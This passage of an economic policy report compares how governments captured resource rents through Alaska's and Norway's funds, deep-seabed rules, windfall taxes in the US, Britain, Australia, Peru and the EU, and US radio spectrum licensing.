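The dividend and public services are also funded from the same withdrawals, so more money for one leaves less for the other. Since the 2019 budget year the state has been allowed to withdraw up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year. The withdrawal for the 2027 budget year is 4.0 billion dollars. These withdrawals provide about two-thirds of the state's general revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Walker, who ran for governor again in 2026, proposed ending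 the programme with a final payment of 10,000 dollars to each resident, according to Stone (2026), *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*. That equals ten years of dividends at the present rate.

The winner of that election, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the constitution. The fund has two accounts, the principal and an earnings reserve that the legislature can spend by simple majority. The trustees of the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation want to merge them. The corporation says this would extend constitutional protection to 95 per cent of the fund, but the legislature would still decide how to divide each year's withdrawal. In *The fiscal amendment* (2026), Brad Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, objects that a merger on its own would let the state draw on principal it cannot now touch whenever earnings fell short. He would accept a merger only if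 the amendment also capped state spending and reserved half of every withdrawal for residents. On the 2027 figures, that half would give each recipient about 3,000 dollars if as many people qualified as in 2016.

The principal is not entirely safe either. In June 2026 it made up 59.4 billion of the fund's 91.9 billion dollars. Another 14.4 billion was unrealised gains on the principal's investments, which become spendable when the fund sells them. Inflation also erodes the principal unless the legislature votes each year to top it up from the earnings reserve. The legislature voted nothing for this in the 2026 budget year, when the top-up would have cost 1.5 billion dollars, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

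### Norway's fund

Norway's parliament created its oil fund by ordinary law in 1990, fifteen years after it first imposed the special tax on oil. The fund has no constitutional guarantee and pays no dividend. By law, all of the state's net oil income goes into the fund, and parliament then withdraws whatever it needs to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget. If that deficit is as large as the oil income, none of the income stays in the fund.

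Norway's fund stayed empty at first because the country was in a recession and running deficits in the early 1990s. Some sources date the first deposit to 1995 and others to 1996, because the finance ministry transferred the surplus from the 1995 budget in May 1996. The law creating the fund therefore came after oil rent had begun to flow but before there was a surplus to deposit.

Once the fund began to grow, parliament needed a rule for spending it. Since 2001 governments have aimed to spend, on average, only the fund's expected return after inflation, which they put at 4 per cent a year until 2017 and at 3 per cent since. The rule is a political guideline, not a law, and it allows more spending in a recession. *Premature Funds* (Bauer and Mihalyi 2018) puts the fund's value at the end of 2016 at 927 billion dollars. By 2025 it was worth about twice as much.

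### Funds without revenue

Norway's example has encouraged many governments to set up a fund as soon as geologists discover a resource. Kenya's government called for one within months of its oil discovery in 2012, when over 60 per cent of Kenyans lived on less than 2 dollars a day, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *The $3.5 Trillion Question*. Bauer and Mihalyi, who worked with the same institute, call such funds premature and partly blame foreign economists, bankers and lawyers for recommending them.

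Their main objection is that a government with debts loses money by saving. Ghana set up two funds in 2011, soon after it began producing oil, and managed them openly and cautiously. The funds earned about 1 per cent a year. Over the same period the government borrowed more than 3 billion dollars on international markets and was paying over 9 per cent on its latest bond. At those rates, using the 485 million dollars the funds held at the end of 2016 to repay debt would have saved Ghana almost 39 million dollars a year.

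Mongolia kept its fund's money in local banks at 7 to 9 per cent interest while paying 14 per cent on its short-term domestic debt. In 2016 it spent more on interest than on health care. It then passed a law that required saving more of its mineral revenue.

This argument assumes that the government would otherwise have repaid debt. If it would have wasted the money, losing 39 million dollars a year could be worth accepting to keep 485 million. But a fund restrains a government only if the government cannot easily borrow to replace what it has saved, and Ghana borrowed several times as much as it saved. Norway's law avoids this problem because the fund keeps money only when the whole budget is in surplus.

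Other funds had nothing to save. São Tomé and Príncipe set one up in 2004 and Cyprus in 2013, but by 2018 neither country had produced much oil or gas. Even an empty fund needs staff and offices. Bauer and Mihalyi add that a fund can itself become a special interest, and that a fund that also spends money at home may help politicians evade parliamentary control. The Natural Resource Governance Institute found that half of all resource funds were too opaque to study.

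Bauer and Mihalyi nevertheless concede that there may be "sound logic" in an early fund. It can keep special interests from capturing the revenue before there are rules for it, and a government is more likely to accept strict disclosure at that stage. Gruening made the same case in Alaska.

Tanzania has tried to get the benefit of an early rule without its drawbacks. Its law requires the government to start saving once gas revenue passes a set threshold, and Mexico has a similar arrangement. In 2018 Bauer and Mihalyi thought Tanzania unlikely to reach the threshold in the foreseeable future, so the rule had been little burden. But a government that would rather spend the money can raise the threshold as revenue approaches it.

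### The deep seabed

Outside national waters, parts of the ocean floor are covered in nodules that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1982 the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared this seabed and its minerals the common heritage of humankind, which no state may claim. The International Seabed Authority is supposed to license mining and share the financial benefits fairly, with particular regard to developing countries. The convention also provided for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company.

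Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially, so the size of any rent was unknown. But governments had a good idea of who would receive it, because only a few rich countries had companies that could mine at such depths. The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, and most industrial countries refused to ratify the convention on the agreed terms.

In 1994 a second agreement loosened those terms. It cancelled limits on production, a fixed annual fee of 1 million dollars, the member states' duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine and the companies' duty to make their technology available to it. It also let groups of states on the Authority's governing council block decisions. The agreement kept the principle of common ownership but removed most of the provisions that would have cost companies or rich states money. Most industrial countries then joined, although the United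 States did not.

By July 2026 the Authority had 172 member states but still no rules under which a company could start mining, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Forty-six countries wanted a moratorium or a pause because too little is known about the environmental damage. Members also had not agreed on how to share the benefits. Some delegates doubted that mining would earn the Authority much, and part of the proceeds may have to compensate countries whose mines on land lose business.

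The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has found a way around the Authority. Its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority. In 2025 the company applied for American permits covering many of the same areas, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the subsidiaries were keeping to their contracts, and the subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before an international tribunal. In July 2026 the tribunal told both sides not to aggravate the dispute.

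The American agency in charge has certified the exploration application, and conservation groups have sued over the certification, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). In November the company expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If it receives both, it could mine under American law without the Authority's approval.

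### What kept a fund alive

Constitutional protection kept royalties going into Alaska's fund in the years when Alberta, under similar pressure, stopped its deposits. The Fraser Institute's *Repairing Alberta's Heritage Fund for the Long Term* recommends that Alberta write its savings rule into the constitution too. But Norway's fund became far larger under an ordinary law that any parliamentary majority could repeal. The seabed convention is harder to amend than Alaska's constitution or Norway's law, and it did not bind states that had not joined it.

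The constitution also does not explain why Alaska saved so much of its investment income. The legislature could have spent the earnings reserve on public services by simple majority, as Alberta spent its fund's income. But until 2018, almost all the money that left Alaska's fund went to dividends, which totaled $24.4 billion. Alberta paid no regular dividend. When its government consulted citizens in 1995, most of those who replied wanted to keep the fund for future generations, but this support did not bring back regular deposits.

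This fits Pierson's argument about laws that create their own defenders. But Alaska had plenty of other oil revenue for most of those years, so its politicians had little need for the fund's income. The dividend may have protected the fund from other claims, but when the state did need the money, a governor halved the dividend in a single year and the legislature let him.

The amount of money available at the start mattered less. Alberta began with more than 2 billion dollars and soon stopped saving, while Norway's fund stayed empty for its first five years but lasted. But Norway was already a large oil producer when it created its fund in 1990, and Alaska had a giant oilfield and a half-built pipeline when it created its own in 1976. Both governments knew that revenue was coming and did not yet depend on it. Cyprus and São Tomé legislated before they knew whether there would be any revenue.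 So the best time to create a fund may be a few years before the surplus arrives, although two successes in stable democracies are weak evidence for a rule.

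## What windfall taxes passed after profits rose have collected

A government with no public claim in place when prices jump can still pass a windfall tax, although the lobbying models predict that companies will block it. In the United States, President Ford proposed a windfall tax on oil in 1974, a Senate committee approved another in 1975 and President Carter proposed a similar tax in 1977, but none became law. Congress passed one in 1980, when the government could offer the industry something in return.

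### The American oil tax of 1980

The federal government had controlled the price of American oil since 1971. By 1979, oil from older wells sold for about $6 a barrel and would fetch about $24 once the controls ended. President Carter wanted to end the controls to encourage drilling and save energy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*, many people doubted that Congress would agree to this unless it could tax the proceeds. Congress's tax staff expected the end of controls to add more than $400 billion to oil companies' profits by 1990.

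Despite its name, the tax was a charge on each barrel of oil, not on profits. Producers paid a percentage of the difference between the selling price and a base price that rose with inflation. In 1980 the average world price was 32.37 dollars a barrel and the base price for oil from older wells was 12.81 dollars. A major company paid 70 per cent of the difference, or 13.69 dollars. It could deduct this from its taxable income, which saved it about 6.30 dollars in income tax, so the Treasury gained about 7.39 dollars a barrel. Smaller companies paid lower rates, as did all producers on newly discovered oil.

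Congress's forecasters expected the windfall tax on oil to raise 393 billion dollars between 1980 and 1990, or 223 billion after subtracting the income tax lost as a result. It raised 80 billion, or 38 billion net. Receipts in 1981 were 81 per cent of the forecast, but oil prices later fell. Some analysts had expected 50 to 60 dollars a barrel by 1985, but in the summer of 1986 the price dropped to just over 10. Inflation had also raised the base price, above which the tax applied. In 1988 the base price for older wells was 19.54 dollars and the market price averaged 13.25, so there was nothing left to tax. Congress had also cut the rate on new oil in 1981 and exempted small wells owned by independent producers.

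The tax reduced American oil production, though probably not by much. The Congressional Research Service estimated the loss between 1980 and 1986 under different assumptions about how producers respond to lower prices. If a 10 per cent fall in price cuts output by 2 per cent, the loss was 320 million barrels, or 1.2 per cent of production. If it cuts output by 8 per cent, the loss was 1,269 million barrels, or 4.8 per cent.

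The economist Nirupama Rao later measured directly how the tax affected output, using monthly records of 140,672 wells in California. The law taxed similar wells at different rates, so she could compare how their output changed in the same month. An earlier version of her paper, *Taxes and U.S. Oil Production*, found that a 10 per cent fall in the after-tax price cut output by about 3 per cent. Most of the fall came from wells that pumped more slowly, and few owners shut a well because of the tax. The published version, *Taxes and US Oil Production* (Rao 2018), puts the fall in output at 3.0 to 3.7 per cent.

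If Californian wells were typical, a 3 per cent response means the country lost about 480 million barrels, a little under 2 per cent of its production. Rao regards her estimates as an upper limit on the response to a permanent tax, because well owners can wait for a temporary tax to expire. But the estimates cover only existing wells and leave out any exploration that companies gave up. The Congressional Research Service adds that market prices with the tax probably did less damage than controlled prices without it.

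Ronald Reagan promised in his 1980 campaign to repeal the tax, and members of Congress introduced repeal bills the whole time it was in force. None succeeded while the tax was raising money, because the federal government was running large deficits. By 1987 it was raising almost nothing, but producers and the Internal Revenue Service still had to do the paperwork for what Congress's auditors had called "perhaps the largest and most complex tax ever levied on a U.S. industry". It applied to about a million producers, many of them landowners with a small share in a well. Congress repealed it in August 1988. The federal budget had been its main beneficiary, so once the revenue stopped, the tax had few of the defenders that Pierson describes.

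### Britain's one-off tax on privatised utilities

In the 1980s and 1990s Conservative governments sold Britain's telephone, gas, water, electricity and railway companies to private shareholders. Labour argued that the price had been too low and promised a windfall tax in its 1997 manifesto. Gordon Brown, the new chancellor, introduced it two months after the party won the election.

The tax was 23 per cent of the difference between a company's value in its first years after privatisation and the price investors had paid for it. The government estimated that value as nine times the company's average annual profit over up to four years after the sale. If investors bought a company for 1 billion pounds and it then earned 200 million a year, its estimated value would be 1.8 billion, so the windfall would be 800 million and the tax 184 million. The UK Parliament's *Finance (No 2) Act 1997* (1997)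 also covered the successors of companies that had since split up.

Brown expected the windfall levy to raise 5.2 billion pounds in two equal instalments. The Treasury collected 2.6 billion in 1997–98 and expected the same the next year, according to Hansard's *Windfall levy*. No other tax in this section came so close to its forecast.

The companies complained but did not stop the tax. Godsmark (1997) reported in *Budget '97* that British Telecom, which had feared a bill of 1 billion pounds, expected to pay about 500 million and thought a court case was now less likely. By spreading the tax over many companies, the government had made each one less inclined to sue. It also abolished an older levy on gas, which offset most of the bill for Centrica, one of the two halves of British Gas.

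The economic case for such a tax is that it is based on profits from earlier years, so the utilities could not reduce their bills by producing less, as they could with a tax on next year's production. The tax could still affect investment. Anglian Water said it would borrow to pay its 170 million pound bill and would have less to spend on optional projects.

Critics also questioned whether the tax fell on the right people. A City analyst quoted by Godsmark objected that the formula treated companies the state had sold too cheaply the same as companies that had become more efficient. Chennells (1997), in *The windfall tax*, noted that the original buyers had made the gain but a tax on companies did not reach them directly. Someone who bought shares in 1990 and sold them in 1995 paid nothing, while shareholders in 1997 bore the cost.

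Britain had used a similar method in 1981, when a Conservative government charged banks a one-off tax of 2.5 per cent on deposits that paid no interest, because high interest rates had made those deposits very profitable. The government expected to raise 400 million pounds, according to the Institute for Government's *Windfall taxes*.

### Australia's mining tax

In the 2000s Chinese demand pushed up the price of iron ore and coal, and Australian mining companies made very large profits. A tax review led by Ken Henry, the head of the Australian Treasury, recommended a tax on mining rent. On 2 May 2010 Kevin Rudd's Labor government announced a Resource Super Profits Tax of 40 per cent, to start in July 2012. The tax would cover both existing and new mines, and the government forecast that it would raise 12 billion Australian dollars in its first two years.

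As designed, the tax was close to a neutral rent tax. A company would pay only on returns above the interest rate on government bonds, the federal government would bear 40 per cent of any loss, and companies would get back the royalties they paid to the Australian states. The government thought the low threshold was fair because it was sharing the risk. Mining companies placed little value on a refund they might receive only if a project failed years later, and they told the public that the government considered any return above about 6 per cent a "super profit".

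The industry spent about 22 million Australian dollars on a campaign against the tax, mostly on advertising. Its advertisements warned that the tax would eliminate jobs and drive investment abroad, and several companies said they were suspending projects. The government responded with its own advertisements. On 24 June, less than eight weeks after the government announced the tax, Labor's members of parliament replaced Rudd with his deputy, Julia Gillard.

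Gillard stopped the government's advertising, asked the industry to do the same, and within days reached an agreement with BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata, the three largest companies. The new Minerals Resource Rent Tax covered only iron ore and coal, at a rate of 30 per cent that an allowance reduced to 22.5. The government forecast that the tax would raise 10.5 billion dollars in its first two years, but it assumed higher prices than before, so the concession was larger than the difference between the two forecasts suggests.

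Two details of the agreement removed most of the revenue. Companies could deduct the market value of their existing mines in May 2010, when prices were high, over up to 25 years. They could also subtract from the tax all the royalties they paid to the states, including later increases, and several states raised their rates. Suppose a mine was worth 10 billion dollars in 2010, sells ore for 2 billion a year and makes a profit of 1 billion before royalties. It deducts 400 million a year for its 2010 value, and the tax on the remaining 600 million is 135 million. A state royalty of 7.5 per cent of sales comes to 150 million, so the company owes none of that tax.

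Australia's Minerals Resource Rent Tax began in July 2012. The government's budget that year had forecast A$3 billion for the first twelve months, but the tax raised about A$200 million, partly because iron ore and coal prices had fallen. Tony Abbott, the leader of the conservative opposition, promised to abolish the tax. He won the September 2013 election, and his government repealed it a year later.

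Australians still disagree about whether the advertising or Rudd's own mistakes defeated the original tax. Those who blame the companies point to the timing of Rudd's fall and how quickly the new government settled with them. The campaign cost only about one dollar for every 500 that the government expected the tax to raise in two years. The models of lobbying predict this kind of spending once a rent is visible.

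Those who blame the government note that Rudd was already in trouble. In late April he had postponed his carbon trading plan, which he had called an answer to the greatest moral challenge of the time. A Newspoll survey taken on the weekend of the tax announcement, before the advertisements began, showed Labor falling behind the opposition. Gillard explained the change of leader by saying that "a good government was losing its way". Rudd had also announced the tax without negotiating its details with the industry, and had already promised the revenue for a company tax cut and higher pension savings.

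The two explanations are compatible. The campaign worked so quickly because the prime minister was weak, and a popular one might have kept a 40 per cent tax with some concessions. But the companies gained so much from the final terms because they helped draft them and understood the value of their mines better than the officials did, not because of the government's handling.

Australia had introduced a rent tax on oil and gas with much less trouble in the 1980s. Bob Hawke's Labor government passed the Petroleum Resource Rent Tax in 1987 after several years of negotiation, soon after the oil price collapsed. The tax also had a rate of 40 per cent and followed the design of Garnaut and Clunies Ross. It covered offshore projects under newer permits and at first left out the large fields in the Bass Strait and on the North West Shelf. The Bass Strait fields came under it a few years later, when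 it replaced the royalties and other charges on their oil.

The petroleum tax has outlasted governments of both main parties. It exempted existing fields, which gave the strongest incumbents little reason to oppose it, whereas Rudd's tax applied to all the incumbents at once. But companies that built large gas export plants accumulated so many deductions that they paid little of the petroleum tax for years, and in 2023 another Labor government decided to limit how much of their income the deductions could cover.

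### Voluntary payments in Peru

High metal prices also brought a windfall to Peru's mines. During his 2006 presidential campaign, Alan García promised to tax it. Many of the largest mines had contracts with the state that fixed their taxes for ten years or more, so a new tax would either not have applied to them or have led to lawsuits. Once elected, García accepted a voluntary contribution instead. About 40 companies agreed to pay 3.75 per cent of their net profit for five years into funds for nutrition, health, schools and other local projects.

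The companies paid between 2 and 3 billion soles in total, or up to about 1 billion dollars. They kept a large say in how the funds spent the money, and the agreement ended after five years. In 2011 a new president, Ollanta Humala, replaced it with higher royalties and a special tax on mining profits. Companies with fixed-tax contracts agreed to pay a separate charge. The government expected the package to raise 3 billion soles a year, at least as much as the voluntary scheme had raised in all five years. Metal prices soon fell, and the package raised much less than expected.

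The voluntary payments immediately brought in money from companies that the state might have been unable to tax, but they also helped those companies avoid a tax during some of their most profitable years. Humala's later charge on the same companies suggests that García could have asked for more.

### Energy profits after 2022

Energy prices soared when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By July five EU countries, including Italy and Spain, had their own windfall taxes, according to *Implications of the Energy Profits* (2022). In October the EU's governments agreed on a temporary "solidarity contribution" from companies that produce or refine oil, gas and coal. The rate was at least 33 per cent, charged on the part of a company's profit that was more than 20 per cent above its average for 2018 to 2021. A company that had averaged 100 million euros and earned 300 million in 2022 would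 be taxed on the 180 million above 120 million, and would pay at least 59 million.

The European Commission expected the contribution to raise about 25 billion euros. Each country collected its own share, and governments could use an equivalent national tax instead. Because 2022 was almost over, companies could do little to reduce that year's profits, which made the contribution resemble Britain's 1997 tax. The EU normally needs unanimous agreement on taxes, but governments adopted this one under emergency powers that require only a large majority. ExxonMobil challenged that choice in court in December 2022.

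In May 2022 Britain chose to tax future profits with its Energy Profits Levy, which added 25 percentage points to the 40 per cent rate that North Sea producers already paid. The Institute for Government noted that ministers were proud of not taxing past profits, although a tax on future profits is more likely to change what companies do. Companies could not deduct earlier losses or the cost of dismantling old platforms. To protect investment, the government let them deduct £180 for every £100 they invested, which cut their levy by £45.

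The levy was supposed to end by December 2025. Later in 2022 the government raised it to 35 per cent and extended it to March 2028, according to the *Background quality report and guidance to oil and gas statistics September 2025* (2025) from HMRC, the tax authority. In the spring of 2024 it added another year and a price floor that would end the levy early if oil and gas prices fell far enough. That autumn a new Labour government extended the levy to March 2030, raised the total rate to 78 per cent and abolished the extra deduction for most investment.

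The Treasury had forecast that the tax would raise 5 billion pounds in 2022–23. It raised 2.6 billion that year and 3.6 billion in 2023–24, according to HMRC's *Statistics of government revenues from UK oil and gas production September 2024* (2024). The 2.6 billion covers less than a full year, but the government had also raised the rate since the forecast. Receipts then fell to 2.9 billion and 2.5 billion in the next two years (RSM UK, *Higher oil price drives hike in fuel duty revenues*, 2026). The four-year total is about 11.5 billion pounds. Bob Ward of the Grantham Research Institute notes that all taxes on oil and gas production raised 19.6 billion pounds in three years, less than half of the 44 billion the government spent protecting consumers from high energy prices.

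Companies blame the levy for the decline of the North Sea. Writing for the consultancy Xodus, Webb says in *Govts new Oil and Gas Price Mechanism finally matches its intent* (2025) that producers have moved their investment to other countries. In Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025), the Conservative MP Harriet Cross blamed tax and regulation for a £6.2 billion cut in forecast oil and gas revenue. But the Scottish Government's *Government expenditure & revenue Scotland 2025-26* attributes the fall in revenue to lower prices, and North Sea output would be falling anyway because the fields are old. In November 2026 ministers also introduced a bill to ban new licences, according to Enerdata's *The UK moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas licences* (2026), which makes the levy's effect harder to isolate. The levy has probably discouraged some investment,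 but these figures cannot show how much.

### A tax that starts at a price

Britain plans to replace the levy with a permanent tax that applies only when prices are exceptionally high. The draft law of July 2026 would create an Oil and Gas Revenue Levy of 35 per cent on revenue above 90 dollars a barrel for oil and 90 pence a therm for gas, according to the UK government's *Oil and Gas* (2026). Companies would calculate it monthly, and the thresholds would rise with inflation. The new levy is due to start on 1 April 2030, or earlier if prices fall to the present levy's floor.

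The new tax would take much less than the present one. Suppose a barrel costs 40 dollars to produce and sells for 110, for a profit of 70.

| Price of oil | Profit per barrel | Tax under the present 78% rate | Tax under the planned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $40 | $31.20 | $16.00 |
| $110 | $70 | $54.60 | $35.00 |

In the last column, the company pays 40 per cent of its profit in ordinary taxes, plus 7 dollars at the higher price, which is 35 per cent of the 20 dollars above the threshold. The state would take 75 cents of each further dollar, nearly as much as now. Because the new tax falls on revenue, a field with high costs can still owe more in tax than it makes in profit. If a barrel costs 100 dollars to produce and sells for 105, the company would owe 7.25 dollars in tax on a profit of 5. The Treasury considered taxing profit instead but chose revenue, which is simpler to calculate.

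The industry wanted the change much sooner. In November 2025, when the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was looking for billions of pounds, the government decided to keep the existing levy until 2030, according to Energy Connects' *UK Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax in ‘Bitter Blow’ to Sector* (2025). Early in 2026 Reeves was considering an earlier switch, and companies reportedly offered projects worth more than a billion barrels of oil and gas in return. She shelved the plan after war in the Middle East pushed up prices, OGV Energy (2026) reported.

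Receipts from the UK's energy profits levy for July 2026 were £762 million, down from £928 million a year earlier (RSM UK, *Energy profit levy revenues show year-on-year decrease despite oil price hikes*, 2026), even though fossil-fuel prices rose by 83 per cent in the year to September 2026 (Carbon Brief, *UK budget 2026*, 2026). Chancellor John Healey's October Budget was based on forecasts that assume more than a billion barrels from new discoveries will be approved (Lyon, *Healey's Budget prices in wave of fresh North Sea drilling*, 2026). It also raised the surcharge on bank profits (EconoTimes, *UK Budget Pairs Energy Aid With Tax Changes*, 2026).

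A tax triggered by high prices is meant to ensure that a government doesn't have to improvise one during a boom. Britain had such a tax almost ready when a boom came in 2026, but kept its improvised tax because that would raise more. A price trigger therefore binds a government only once it is law, and even then a government short of money may add another tax.

### One-off and recurring taxes

| Tax | What it fell on | Forecast | Collected | Fate |
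|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980 | Each barrel sold in future | $393bn by 1990 | $80bn | Repealed in 1988 |
| Britain, 1997 | Past profits of utilities | £5.2bn | £2.6bn in the first of two equal instalments | Ended as planned |
| Australia, 2012 | Future mining profits | A$3bn in the first year | About A$0.2bn | Repealed in 2014 |
| Britain, 2022 | Future oil and gas profits | £5bn in 2022–23 | £2.6bn | In force until 2030 at the latest |

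The table fits the idea that late taxes do well when they are one-off and fall on companies that cannot move, and badly when they recur and fall on companies still deciding whether to invest. The main reason is that Brown's officials could look up the profits they were taxing, while officials setting the other three taxes had to predict prices, and all three forecasts were too high.

A windfall tax should collect little when there is no windfall, so a shortfall caused by falling prices is a failure only when the government has already committed the money, as Australia's had. The Australian tax also failed for a reason unrelated to prices, because its deductions would have removed most of the tax revenue from a profitable mine.

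The successes on one side of the comparison are few, and they had other advantages. Britain's utilities had regulated prices and customers who could not go elsewhere, and Labour had won a large majority after announcing the tax in its manifesto. On the other side, Norway's special tax of 1975 has lasted for half a century, although it was late, recurring and aimed at active investors. Norway has kept its rate steady, whereas Britain, which now has the same 78 per cent rate, changed the terms of its levy on oil and gas profits three times in two and a half years.

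Companies usually failed to block late taxes, although the simple lobbying model predicts they would succeed. The American, British and European taxes all passed, helped by public anger over prices or by something the government could offer in return. But many other bills failed. In 2006, 14 windfall tax bills were pending in the American Congress, and none became law.

A one-off tax also becomes harder to use a second time. Chennells considered the 1997 tax efficient only if companies believed that the government would not repeat it. Britain imposed windfall taxes on banks in 1981, utilities in 1997 and oil companies in 2022, each time with an assurance that the tax was exceptional, so investors in the next very profitable industry have reason to allow for another.

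## The radio spectrum from free licences to auctions

Norway taxed its oil heavily within six years of finding the Ekofisk field. In 1927 the United States took control of its radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry radio, television and mobile phone signals, but it gave frequencies away until 1994, when it first sold some. New uses for radio kept appearing, so American officials had to decide several times whether to charge for frequencies, sometimes before an industry had formed and sometimes after.

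### Why a frequency earns a rent

Two stations broadcasting on the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other, so only a limited number can operate there. Because newcomers cannot enter once the frequencies are taken, a station with a clear frequency can keep earning more from advertising than it costs to run. In September 1926 AT&T sold its New York station WEAF to the Radio Corporation of America for 1 million dollars. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, reports that 200,000 dollars paid for the equipment and 800,000 for the frequency.

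Some frequencies are worth far more than others. Hazlett uses the economist Harvey Levin's estimates of the rent that American television stations earned from their free licences in 1975. The 492 stations on very high frequencies (VHF) earned 847 million dollars in rent in 1985 prices, or about 1.7 million each. The 177 stations on ultra high frequencies (UHF), which were harder to receive, earned 11 million, or about 63,000 each.

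Regulators also influence the size of the rent. If they license five stations where ten would fit, each of the five earns more. Hazlett argues that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has licensed American broadcasters since 1934, restricted licences in this way for most of its history. Unlike an oil field, a frequency doesn't run out, and engineers keep making higher frequencies usable. A government that has given away one band can therefore still charge for the next.

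### How stations gave up their claims in 1927

A 1912 law let the Secretary of Commerce issue free licences to radio operators. Regular broadcasting began in November 1920, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 stations. The secretary, Herbert Hoover, gave each one a frequency and later stopped issuing new licences. Anyone who wanted a station then had to buy one. In 1924 the *Chicago Tribune* bought one for 50,000 dollars. When the Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence, the department replied in January 1926 that no frequencies were left, and buying a station would have cost the federation about 250,000 dollars. Congress could therefore see the rent, and who was getting it, before it wrote a new radio law.

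In April 1926 a federal court ruled that Hoover had no power to assign frequencies, and in July the acting attorney general agreed. Stations could now use any frequency they liked. By December about 75 new ones had gone on the air and a similar number had changed frequency. One moved to within 40 kilocycles of WGN, the *Tribune*'s station, which sued. An Illinois judge granted an injunction and compared WGN's established use of its frequency to kinds of property that courts already protected. This was only one county court's decision, but if other courts had followed it, the earliest stations might have come to own their frequencies and could have challenged any later charge as a taking of their property.

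Congress acted within weeks, with a resolution of 8 December 1926 that is reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*. It limited broadcasting licences to 90 days and required every applicant to waive in writing any right to a wavelength based on earlier use. The Radio Act of February 1927 kept the waiver and provided for the use of channels "but not the ownership thereof". It also created a Federal Radio Commission, which could issue licences for up to three years, according to the Federal Judicial Center. The waiver, still in the U.S. Code, is a reserved power like those some American states had written into railway charters.

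Congress settled who owned the spectrum and who could change the terms, but it did not set a rate for using it. It acted at almost the last moment when it could easily have settled these questions. Stations paid nothing, and in return they had to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase the Act left undefined.

Hazlett thinks the Act was a bargain that suited the large broadcasters. If courts had recognised rights based on first use, newcomers could have claimed any empty frequency and competed with the large broadcasters. A commission with power to refuse licences could keep newcomers out. In exchange, politicians gained influence over what stations broadcast, which the constitutional protection of free speech would otherwise have prevented. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act, recalled that commercial broadcasters had been the first to suggest the public interest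 standard. Of the 24 frequencies that the new commission cleared for powerful stations, 21 went to stations affiliated with the national networks.

Dill himself gave a different motive, writing that Congress had wanted from the beginning to prevent private ownership of wavelengths. Both accounts can be true, since a large station gave up very little by signing the waiver as long as it expected the commission to renew its licence. Hazlett (2014) points out that Congress re-enacted the whole Radio Act in the Communications Act of 1934, after seven years of seeing how it worked, which suggests that it liked the results. But by 1934 the broadcasters were much better organised, so Congress may have kept the law because changing it had become harder.

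### Two attempts to reserve channels

In May 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield tried to use the reserved power. Their amendment to the Communications Act would have cancelled every broadcasting licence and given a quarter of all radio facilities to educational, religious, farming, labour and other non-profit organisations. Wagner said that commercial stations had captured 98 per cent of broadcasting without paying the government anything.

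The debate in the Congressional Record (1934) shows that the law was not the main obstacle. When William Borah asked whether licence holders had rights that the government must respect, Wagner read out the waiver each of them had signed. Dill replied that the government could not cut off a licence before it expired. But licences then lasted only six months, so Wagner changed his amendment to cancel them after six months instead of 90 days.

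Dill's stronger objection was that the amendment let non-profit stations sell enough airtime to cover their costs, and he expected them to become ordinary commercial stations. He added that the Radio Commission had received only 81 applications for educational stations by 1932 and had granted 59 of them in full or in part. Wagner answered that small church-run stations had asked for more time and lost out to commercial stations that were "more persuasive".

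The industry also asked for more study before any decision. In April its trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters, had criticised Dill's own bill in *NAB Reports* (1934) for "legislating before investigation". Senator Wallace White wanted a new commission to study the subject over the summer, and thought the amendment would go through American radio "like a tornado". The Senate rejected the amendment by 42 votes to 23, with 31 senators not voting. The Act instead required the new FCC to study a quota. The FCC held hearings that autumn and advised Congress against a quota in January 1935.

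Non-profit broadcasters did better with television. In 1948 the FCC stopped licensing new stations while it worked out how to avoid interference and whether to open the UHF band. The FCC expected the freeze to last a few months, but it lasted three and a half years, and Commissioner Frieda Hennock used the time to argue for educational channels. The FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* (1952) ended the freeze that April. According to Time's *TV Thaw*, the order provided for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities and set aside 242 of them for non-commercial educational use.

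| | Radio, 1934 | Television, 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Share for non-profit use | 25% of all facilities | 242 of 2,053 channels, or 12% |
| Effect on existing stations | All lose their licences and must reapply | The 108 stations on the air stay, though dozens must change channel |
| Advertising on reserved channels | Allowed, to cover costs | Not allowed |
| Who decided | The Senate, 23 to 42 | The FCC, with one of seven commissioners dissenting, one dissenting in part and one not taking part |

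Timing explains some of this difference. In 1934 the non-profit share would have come from stations that were already using the frequencies, while in 1952 most channels were unused. The FCC had also reserved 20 of 100 FM radio channels in 1945, before the band had many listeners. By 1952, though, investors could already see what a television station in a large city earned, and five companies had applied for stations in the Tampa area, where the FCC planned to reserve Channel 3. The *Tampa Times* wanted the channel for commercial use, according to the FCC's order, which the trade magazine *Broadcasting Telecasting* reprinted in its *Final TV Report* (1952).

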